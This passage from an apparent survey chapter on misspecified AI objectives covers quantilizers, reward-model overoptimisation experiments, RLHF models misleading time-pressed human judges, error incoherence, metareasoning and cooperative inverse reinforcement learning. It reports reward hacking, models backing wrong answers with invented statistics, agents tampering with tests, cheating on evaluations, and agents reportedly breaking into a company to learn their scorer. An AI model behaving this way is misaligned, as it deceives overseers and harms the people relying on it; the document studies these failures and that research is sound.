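The factor 1/p appears because the designer writes the objective before anyone knows which outcomes the machine can reach. If p is one in a billion, we can sort all outcomes into a billion groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The machine will choose the top-scoring outcome in that group. So the objective has to rank a safe outcome first in a large share of the groups, and the expression in square brackets is the average number of bits this takes per group.

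With a threshold of 0.5 and w = 0.001, the expression in brackets is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Nobody could write that by hand, but it is a modest amount of training data. Marklund and colleagues say that specifying a single outcome for the grid program might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

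This estimate is less convincing than the theorem. Describing one outcome in full may take terabytes, but the designer only has to convey enough information to pick out a safe one. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, that takes about 10 bits. It takes terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. They might be that rare if an outcome is a raw stream of data, because nearly all such streams are noise. If a machine can group outcomes by what matters to people, it is much less clear that safe ones are so rare.

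The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, however similar. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption in a second theorem, which lets the machine generalise perfectly within a group of equally good outcomes but not at all between groups. The bound keeps the same form, and they argue that 1/p could still be in the millions or billions. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

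### Limiting the search

The woman with frauds among her funds did best with a machine that compared five or six funds. Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can convey, some objective that fits in those bits, optimised to some limited degree, gives a better expected result than the contemporary value. The theorem assumes only that the best uninformed ways of acting sometimes differ in how well they turn out. It does not give the size of the gain or a way to find the right amount of optimisation.

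The best number of funds to compare may be very difficult to find. If only one fund in 100,000 were a fraud, the best machine for her would compare about 300. But if designers chose 300 on that belief and one fund in 1,000 was actually a fraud, she would lose about 24 points on average. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation becomes harmful, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on how far developers optimise it.

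One design, the quantilizer, limits the harm even when no one knows which options are bad. Jessica Taylor developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced it. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, an ordinary, acceptably safe way of acting, such as picking a fund at random. It ranks the options by the proxy objective and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution.

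A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution to choose any given option. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's, whatever is wrong with the proxy. A random fund has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a fraud, so the base distribution's expected harm from fraud is 100/1,000 = 0.1. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1, and here it is exactly 1 because every fraud is in the top tenth. The other funds in the top tenth are worth about 1.76 on average, so her overall expected gain is about 0.74. This is slightly more than the best maximiser gives her, and it does not turn into a loss when the machine can compare more funds.

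A smaller q makes the quantilizer more like a maximiser. At q = 0.01 the expected harm from fraud is 10, and she loses about 7.6 overall. So the designer still has to choose q well, but can base that choice on the risk of ordinary behaviour, which is easier to estimate than the harm from the worst option a search might find.

The guarantee also depends on the base distribution being safe. *When to use quantilization* considers a teacher who supplies both the demonstrations and the reward function. The teacher may leave some failures out of the reward function, but not the mistakes they often make. If the woman's own habits led her to a fraud one time in 20, and the machine used those habits as its base distribution, the limit on expected harm with q = 0.1 would be 50 instead of 1.

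Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions, assuming that the harms are independent. If each of ten purchases can do harm only by itself, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 multiplies the total expected harm by at most 10. But if the harm comes from one combination of ten purchases, and the machine makes each of them ten times as likely, the combination becomes 10 billion times as likely.

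This kind of safety also limits how often the machine picks rare but very good plans. If one research plan in a billion would lead to a cure for a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks such a plan at most once in 100 million attempts.

### Objectives that judge actions, and machines that do not maximise

Marklund and colleagues contrast outcome-based objectives with those that judge the machine's actions directly, as when a machine learns to imitate people. If a machine is rewarded for checking funds the way a careful adviser would, it has no incentive to look for the highest reported return. But imitation requires someone to demonstrate the task, and nobody yet knows how to cure cancer. A designer can reward a machine for curing it without that knowledge. Developers train many current language models in both ways, first to imitate text and then to earn rewards.

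The theorems also assume that the machine maximises its objective. Maier and colleagues point out that no trained system does, because the system may be unable to represent the best behaviour, its training data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best solution the system could represent. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their theory, which is that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the system, so a deployed system is not explicitly optimising anything. They do not settle when such a system is safe.

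Stopping early is much like comparing fewer funds, so it can make real systems safer than the theorems suggest. But finite data can also give a system a different objective from the one its designers wrote. Maier and colleagues describe an image classifier that learned to associate insects with foliage, and so may fail to recognise an insect on an unusual background. A system that competently pursues the wrong feature has a second proxy error in addition to any in the written objective.

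Maier and colleagues go further and argue that harmful over-optimisation is plausibly the default, since the conditions for a better result are narrow. Their argument shows that nobody can guarantee a good result, but not that a bad one is likely. In the example with normal luck, a large error did no net harm at any level of optimisation. Nobody has proved which kind of error real systems mostly have, and finding out will require measurement.

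### Uncertainty about the objective

A machine can sometimes avoid these losses by treating its score as evidence of what people want, but it needs information about the kinds of error the score contains.

If luck is normally distributed, the best estimate of a fund's true value is half its score. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the uncertain machine buys the same fund as before. Its shortfall comes from missing information, which accounting for uncertainty does not supply.

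Uncertainty makes a large difference when luck is heavy-tailed. A fund with a score of 4 is worth about 1 on average, while a fund with a score of 100 is worth about 0.03, because only luck could have produced such a high score. A machine that accounted for this would buy a fund with a score near 4 and ignore those with much higher scores. If it accounted for the frauds, it would avoid any fund with implausibly high returns. In both cases, comparing more funds would no longer hurt her.

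Averaging over what the designer might have meant does not make up for a message that is too short. In an appendix, Marklund and colleagues consider a machine that values each outcome at the average of the values that outcome could have, given the designer's message. The bound on information has the same form for this machine as for one that takes the message literally.

But their machine uses its knowledge of the world only to make plans, never to learn more about what people want. Marklund and colleagues suggest that machines could also learn what people want from the environment. The grid program, for instance, could infer from the existing safety limits that engineers had reasons for setting them where they are. Uncertainty about what people want also gives a machine a reason to accept correction, as in the off-switch game.

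### Correcting the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that eventual harm is no longer guaranteed if designers can revise an objective once they see its effects. At regular intervals, the person in their model gives the machine a new objective or switches it off. Each new objective should target the attributes that currently matter most to her relative to the resources they use.

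In the example where revenue reduces well-being, each extra point of revenue does more good than harm until the gain reaches 10 points. If the person overseeing the machine checks every 5 points, she can stop it at 10, with a net gain of 5. If the machine gains 40 points of revenue between checks, she finds a net loss of 40 the first time she looks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore require that the machine not change the world too quickly for people to react. They also assume that it reduces attributes left out of its objective only when this improves something in the objective. Without this assumption, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

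They also consider a machine that keeps every omitted attribute exactly as it was. Its gains on a suitable proxy are then real gains, and if the person also updates the objective regularly, the process leads to the best possible state. This is hard because the machine has to protect things that nobody has listed.

Correction also depends on how well the person can judge what the machine offers. Suppose the woman reviews each fund before the machine buys it. She accepts every honest fund but catches only 90% of the frauds, and whenever she rejects a fund, the machine offers the one with the next-highest score. Her review has the same effect as making frauds ten times rarer. With 100 funds, her expected result improves from −7 to about +1.5. With 10,000 funds, there are about ten frauds, and they all score higher than the honest funds, so she will probably accept a fraud before she reaches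 an honest fund. Her expected result is then about −62. For it to be positive, she would have to catch at least 99.6% of the frauds.

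## What experiments show about capability and loss

A better search could help the woman choosing a fund or do her great harm, depending on the errors in the scores. To find out which outcome is more common, researchers need a machine whose decision quality they can vary, an objective that is slightly wrong, and a separate measure of what people want. That last measure is expensive, so most experiments have used simulations or a computer program in place of human judges.

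### Larger programs with a wrong reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used reinforcement learning to train programs on four simulated tasks. They wrote nine plausible proxies for the true objectives, trained programs of different sizes on each proxy, and scored the programs on the true objective. The largest neural networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

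| Task | True objective | Proxy | True reward as the programs grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No drop |
| Traffic | The same | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | The same | Average speed instead of commute time | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | The same | Speed near the merge only | Sudden drop |
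| COVID-19 rules | Low health, economic and political costs | Too small a penalty for health costs | No drop |
| COVID-19 rules | The same | Political cost left out | Sudden drop |
| Atari game | Points, with smooth movement | Too small a penalty for jerky movement | No drop |
| Atari game | The same | A penalty for shooting | No drop |
| Insulin doses | Low cost to the patient | Health risk instead of cost | Drop, but not sudden |

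In the task that used average speed as a proxy for commute time, the smaller programs let a car merge from a ramp onto a highway. The larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the cars already on the highway did not have to slow down. For example, if ten cars average 15 metres per second when the tenth one merges, and the other nine can drive at 20 when it stops, then stopping it raises the average to 18, counting the stopped car. The proxy improves even though the passengers in that car never arrive.

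Most of the proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, even in the behaviour of the trained programs. Other kinds of capability mattered besides size. Training an Atari program for longer first raised the true reward and then lowered it, on a proxy where larger networks had not reduced it. In a traffic task, finer control over acceleration reduced the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same.

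In the insulin experiment, larger programs lowered the health risk but used more insulin. Whether this is a loss depends on what the patient wants. Pan and colleagues count it as one because they assume the patient cares about expected cost. At their prices, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units, and the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. A patient with good insurance might well call the same treatment an improvement.

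These results show a growing shortfall. The passengers on the ramp would surely have been better off driving themselves, so they suffered net harm. But the study compares larger programs with smaller ones, so it does not establish net harm to travellers as a group.

The sudden drops are also a problem for anyone who monitors such systems, because successful tests on smaller programs give little warning of them. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad programs by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller one. Every detector they reported performed near or below chance on at least one of five tasks.

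### Searching harder against a learned reward

Network size is an indirect measure of how hard a machine searches. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, varied the search directly. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons between pairs of a chatbot's answers. They then optimised the chatbot against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

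They searched in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, as the machine did with the funds. The other method was reinforcement learning. With both, the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised chatbot and the original one, these formulas fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

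A larger α means a larger gain, and a larger β means that over-optimisation sets in sooner. The original chatbot has R = 0.

Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so if picking the best of 20 answers gives the highest gold score, picking the best of about 9,700 is no better than taking the first answer. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

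If the proxy's errors had been normally distributed and independent of the true reward, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues think it fell mainly because the search reached kinds of answers the proxy had not learned to judge. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data but stop being better beyond some length. Larger proxies had a lower β, and more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.

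In a comparison of chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger one did not over-optimise more. It started out better and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This qualifies Pan and colleagues' finding that larger programs exploit a wrong reward more. A larger traffic program could probably carry out strategies that a smaller one could not, whereas both chatbots could already write almost any answer. The comparison covered only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

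Gao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if developers collected fresh judgements and retrained the proxy along the way. If α and β stay the same in each round and the distances add up, k rounds give

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Two rounds would then double both the highest attainable gold score and the distance at which it occurs. They did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become too short. Still, it is a reason to think that correcting an objective repeatedly helps much more than improving it slightly at the start.

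The fall from the peak is a shortfall. A score below zero means that optimisation has made the chatbot worse than it was, but showing net harm would require a comparison with people who had no chatbot. The labels contained no errors from fatigue or oversight, since they always favoured the answer with the higher gold score. The loss in this experiment therefore came from fitting a limited reward model to perfect judgements. Gao and colleagues recognise that the difference between what people choose and what they want causes further loss, which their setup leaves out.

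### What later work changed

The rise and fall also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods like direct preference optimization, using GPT-4 to judge which answers were better. The reinforcement learning formula fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, which is the best-of-n formula, fit about equally well, so the results support the rise and fall more strongly than they support either formula. Correcting for a preference for long answers did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

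Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, the gain over the original chatbot is at most

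$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Past a certain point, allowing more divergence is useless unless judges also supply more comparisons. More comparisons are not a cheap remedy, however. Ignoring the constants, doubling the gain that 600 comparisons can support would take 600<sup>4</sup> of them, or about 130 billion.

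Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. This n grew roughly with √log M, which explained 97 to 99% of the variation when the labels had no errors. Growth with log M fit nearly as well, and for the smallest proxy the two fits were indistinguishable. Growth in proportion to M or √M fit far worse.

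The researchers then added random Bradley–Terry errors, which changed about a third of the labels. The same pattern appeared, slightly less cleanly. Careless judges who err at random therefore seem to leave the basic relationship intact, but this result doesn't help with judges who all make the same mistake.

No people took part in this experiment either, and the researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed chatbot instead of training a new one. Each result also depends on the developer stopping at the peak, which is hard to find without access to the true reward.

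### Training on the approval of people in a hurry

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models further with RLHF and asked people to judge answers from before and after this training. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether each program was correct.

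Each question about a passage had two possible answers, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. One reward model for this task was trained on people's general preferences between chatbots, and another on judgements of such arguments. In a pilot study for the programming task, people mostly checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, so the proxy imitated a shortcut people take when short of time.

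| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After the training, people approved of more of the answers, but the answers were hardly more correct than before. With the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than a coin toss. They were making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after the training.

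The trained model backed its wrong answers with invented statistics and selected quotations, and its programs were harder to read. In one case, its program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58%. But the trained model's program passed every test the judges wrote, and the earlier model's program failed the first one.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found that the training program cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. They estimated that this made 86 to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models received no passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same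 letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three setups, using full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but again cut the passages short and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the older setup as well as on the missing text. The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other aids.

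The question-answering result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The human measurements are still informative about a narrower case, in which the reward comes from a judge who lacks the information to check an answer. In that case, people accepted more wrong answers from the trained model, as the example of the software assistant that hid its error messages would suggest. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, but they found that the length limits had also cut off about 30% of the programming problems, which may have exaggerated the programming result too.

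They also agree that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and point out that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. In the original experiment, training produced a shortfall because people's answers became barely more correct when a large improvement was possible. Nobody did the tasks without a model's answer, so it is unknown whether people suffered net harm. In the corrected version, the same kind of optimisation improved people's answers because the reward depended on information about the truth.

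### Failures that point in no direction

The worry in all of these experiments is that a machine pushes steadily towards the wrong thing, but a machine can also fail differently every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines which kind of failure becomes more common as AI improves.

Suppose a program should set a thermostat to 20 degrees. One program sets it to 23 every time. Another alternates between 17 and 23. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first is consistently wrong and the second is right on average. A third program alternates between 19 and 25. Its average setting is 22, which is 2 degrees too high, and each setting is 3 degrees from that average. Statisticians call the consistent part of an error bias and the inconsistent part variance:

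$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} = 2^2 + 3^2 = 13$$

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0% for the first program, 100% for the second and 9/13, or 69%, for the third. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of this measure based on KL divergence, and for programming, they compared which tests the code passed on each attempt.

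The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI should behave in safety-relevant situations. Across these tasks, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

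Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty alone might explain this. To check, the researchers split each question's attempts at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, even though the two groups were about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced incoherence in all but Sonnet 4. So when a model happens to reason longer on one attempt, it often seems to be a sign that the reasoning has gone off track.

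On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were as incoherent or more so, although this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

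Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while people are better served. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, the total error drops from 10 to 3, but incoherence rises from 40% to 67%. The study is therefore better evidence of the form that losses take than of their size.

### What follows if failures are erratic

Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, the theorems in which a machine lowers people's utility without limit describe real systems less well, because those theorems need a machine that consistently pursues the same goal. A single accident can still be terrible, but unrelated accidents do not consistently advance one goal, and a second attempt will often reveal the mistake in the first.

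Averaging E independent attempts divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. Watching a person for longer helps for the same reason when her errors are random. With nine attempts, the third thermostat program's error would fall from 4 + 9 = 13 to 4 + 1 = 5. The researchers confirmed this pattern with o4-mini on science questions. Averaging works for answers, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

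These findings are only partly reassuring, because measuring bias requires a known right answer, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. For open-ended questions about safety, they could measure only how much the answers varied. The method is therefore hardest to use for decisions where nobody has written down what people want, which are also the hardest cases for value alignment.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its designers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks. Where it is not, they worry that it will become the main source of error as models become more capable, because variance and the first gap should both shrink. Their results are therefore compatible with the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found, and they conclude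 that their findings make research on wrongly specified goals more important.

A machine can also pursue one goal in different ways. A coding program that always tries to get a high score without doing the work may tamper with a different test on each attempt. Much of its error would then count as variance, even though its goal never changed. Erratic results are therefore only weak evidence that a machine has no consistent goal.

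A failure involving more recent models is hard to describe as random error because it seemed directed at a goal. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer of their evaluation worked. We cannot tell from one incident how common such failures are.

### Measuring alignment and capability separately

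Cheating also makes capability hard to measure. METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at anywhere from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. Cheating can be a very good decision judged by the score but a very bad one judged by the task, so a single test result mixes the two things that Russell's third objective is to relate.

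Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues varied the accuracy of the proxy and the amount of search independently, so their experiments come closest to separating the effects of the two, but both used a reward model in place of people. Wen and colleagues used people, but compared only two stages of training. Pan and colleagues varied capability in several ways, but they chose their proxies by hand and could not rank them by how wrong they were.

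None of these experiments varies alignment and decision quality independently in a realistic setting, and none includes a group of people working without the machine. A small experiment could do both. Researchers would give people a task with known payoffs, such as choosing an insurance plan for a described household, and randomly assign them either no assistant or one of several that differ in how well they search and how accurate their objectives are. Researchers could then measure the shortfall by comparing participants' choices with the best available plan, and the net harm by comparing them with the unaided group's choices. A short task would still miss slow effects, such as people losing the habit of checking.

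## When the machine itself has too little time to compute the best action

An assistant that helps someone choose an insurance plan could compare plans for hours, but the person wants an answer before leaving the website. Any machine that acts in the world has to stop computing at some point. Even if its objective is exactly right, it can serve people badly by computing for too short or too long a time, or by computing the wrong thing.

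### What a minute of thought is worth

In 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published a theory of when to stop, called rational metareasoning. It treats each piece of thinking, such as looking one move further ahead in a game, as an action with benefits and costs. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses their central quantity, the value of computation, which in words is

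$$\text{value of computation} = \mathbb{E}[\text{value of the action chosen after thinking}] - \text{value of the action it would choose now} - \text{cost of delay}$$

If no available computation has a positive value, the machine should stop thinking and act.

Suppose a machine must choose between two plans that look equally good, though one is actually 10 points better. If it chooses now, it has a 50% chance of picking the better one. Another minute of computation would raise that chance to 80%, for an expected gain of 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. If each minute of delay reduces the result by 2 points, the net expected gain from computing for that minute is 1 point.

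A second minute might raise the chance of choosing the better plan from 80% to 90%. That gains 1 point and costs 2, so the machine should act after the first minute. Even if the second minute made the right choice certain, it would gain only 2 points and break even. But if one plan were better by 30 points instead of 10, the first minute would gain 9 points and the second 3, and both would be worthwhile.

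Thinking also brings diminishing returns in current language models. *ReasonLab* (2026) tested several on multiple-choice questions. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.7 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.1. Raising the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added only 0.5 to 2.1 points across four model families. The gain was small partly because the models often did not use the extra tokens, so the result shows less about how much they would gain by thinking eight times as long.

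The rule is hard to apply because a machine has to estimate what a computation will be worth before doing it. A common shortcut is to judge each computation as if it were the last one before the machine acts. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used this shortcut in a program for the board game Othello. It soundly beat a program that used a standard search method and judged positions in the same way, even though it examined far fewer of them.

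Russell and Wefald also showed that the shortcut does not always work. Suppose one minute of thought reveals nothing about the two plans, but two minutes reveal which is better. Knowing this gains 5 points and each minute of thought loses 2, so thinking for two minutes gains 1 point overall. A machine that evaluates each minute separately calculates that the first would gain nothing and lose 2 points, so it never starts.

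Looking further ahead is a difficult remedy. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) reports that when programs predicted the effects of several rounds of thinking, their errors accumulated and they performed poorly. Metareasoning, or deciding how to think, also takes time. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), perfect metareasoning will often take more time than it saves, but some metareasoning can be better than none.

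### Thinking hard about the wrong objective

The value of computation depends on how much better one plan is than another, which the machine measures by its own objective. If the objective is wrong, the machine will also misjudge which computations are worth doing.

Suppose the two plans are flights to a wedding. The machine's objective scores the cheaper flight 10 points higher. The traveller would prefer the other flight by 10 points, because the cheaper one leaves her 35 minutes to change planes. The machine hasn't yet worked out which flight is cheaper after fees, but a minute of computing will raise its chance of picking that flight from 50% to 80%. By its objective, this adds 3 points, or 1 point after subtracting 2 for the delay. But the traveller's chance of getting the flight she prefers falls from 50% to 20%, so she loses 5 points, including 2 for the delay.

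Now suppose the machine has probability q of having the right objective, and that otherwise her preference is the reverse. The minute is then worth

$$3q - 3(1-q) - 2 = 6q - 5$$

This is positive only if q is above 5/6, or about 83%, so a machine that is 70% sure of its objective should pick a flight at random rather than spend the minute comparing fees.

A wrong objective can also make the machine stop too early. If the two flights cost the same, a machine that scores flights only by price gains nothing by comparing them further. It will pick one at once, although a minute spent checking the connections might have gained her 3 points.

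How much a delay matters also depends on what people want. Someone booking a holiday may be happy to wait an hour for a better itinerary, while someone whose flight has just been cancelled may not want to wait a minute. The machine therefore needs some estimate of a person's preferences to decide how long to spend working them out.

### The cost of planning when the reward is hidden

A machine that is unsure what someone wants can plan to learn it while acting, but this multiplies the possibilities it has to consider. This happens in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which only the human knows the reward.

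*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a person and a robot cooking together. The person knows which recipe she wants, but the robot does not. At each step, each prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing, and they score 1 point if they complete her recipe.

What the robot should learn from seeing her prepare bread depends on what she would have done if she had wanted soup. A plan for the pair therefore has to specify her action for every recipe she might want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything both players see but doesn't know which recipe she wants. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and her a rule, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup".

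This turns a game for two players into a problem for one decision-maker who cannot see one important fact. Computer scientists call this a partially observed decision problem, and they already had methods for solving it. But the coordinator has a huge number of rules to choose from. If she has |A<sub>H</sub>| possible actions, the robot has |A<sub>R</sub>|, and there are |Θ| possible rewards, the number of choices at each step is

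$$|A_H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A_R|$$

With two ingredients, each player has three possible actions. The coordinator then has 3² × 3 = 27 choices with two recipes and 2,187 with six.

Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid searching through the rules. Their method plans backwards from the end of the game, so each plan it considers for the robot already specifies how the robot would respond to each of her actions. Because she knows her own recipe, the method can work out her best action for each recipe separately. With six recipes, this means comparing three actions six times instead of considering 729 rules. Only the robot's three actions are left to search, and Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting plan is still optimal.

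| Possible recipes | Choices per step, old method | Time, old method | Time, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the new method was about 3,500 times faster. With a third ingredient, the new method took five seconds, while the old one had not finished after two hours.

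The new method can also plan for a person who doesn't always take her best action. It can use the Boltzmann model of her behavior, or any other model in which her choices depend on how good each action is. In simulations with four recipes, the robot and a simulated person made the right meal more than 90% of the time if she chose actions that would be informative to the robot, even when she made random errors. If she acted as though she were alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time when she made no errors and about 40% when she did.

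These savings are large, but the problems the method can solve are still small. It has to keep track of every reward the person might have, and nobody can list what people want as a handful of recipes. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that they are far from solving value alignment in the real world.

### Rules for easy cases, bargaining for hard ones

The problem grows further when a decision affects several people who want different things. One approach, contractualism, is to do what those people would agree to under fair conditions. Working out what they would agree to may take more time, information and computing power than a machine has. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that machines approximate the agreement and decide in each case how close the approximation should be.

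They measure the quality of an agreement by multiplying together what each person gains from it. Suppose one arrangement gives two neighbours 4 points each and another gives them 9 and 1. The products are 16 and 9, so the first is better, although the second has the larger total. The machine then picks a method m, which leads to an arrangement x<sub>m</sub>, so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

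Here Δu<sub>i</sub> is person i's gain and C is the cost of using the method. This applies the value of computation to moral reasoning, because a method with a higher C is worthwhile only if it improves the agreement by more than the extra cost.

The slowest method is to gather the people and let them negotiate. Simulating the negotiation is faster, and one of the fastest methods is to apply a rule that usually gives the result people would have agreed to. A ban on noise after 10 pm is one such rule. It gives the wrong answer on New Year's Eve if every neighbour has agreed to a late party, but a machine that takes the rule's purpose into account could make an exception.

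Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four language models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini). They used 120 easy cases and 120 hard ones, each about an AI agent that could break a rule. In one hard case, a project will fail unless the agent retrieves a work email from the private archive of Chloe, a team member who is away. Success would bring the team a $1.2 million bonus pool and secure Chloe's job for two years. In one easy case, the agent could save its user about 15 minutes by opening a colleague's confidential genetic data, but the colleague might lose his research licence as a result.

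The researchers gave the models four different sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Easy cases | Hard cases | Length of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | Nearly perfect | Noticeably less accurate | Very short |
| Apply simple rules | Nearly perfect | Low accuracy | Short |
| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Longest |
| Choose between rules and negotiation first | Nearly perfect | Between rules and negotiation | Between rules and negotiation |

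In Chloe's case, DeepSeek R1 refused to open the archive when it applied rules but agreed when it simulated a negotiation. When it could choose the method, it judged that the case was unusual and the stakes were high, so it simulated a negotiation and agreed. Choosing the method first helped o4-mini, the smallest of the four models, the most.

The test shows that these models can trade effort for accuracy when instructed to, but it is weak evidence that their answers are right. The researchers decided the correct answers by asking what would benefit everyone, and models given the negotiation instructions had to work out the same thing. The correct answer was also always to break the rule in hard cases and keep it in easy ones. A test with unusual, high-stakes cases in which the rule should hold would be much more demanding.

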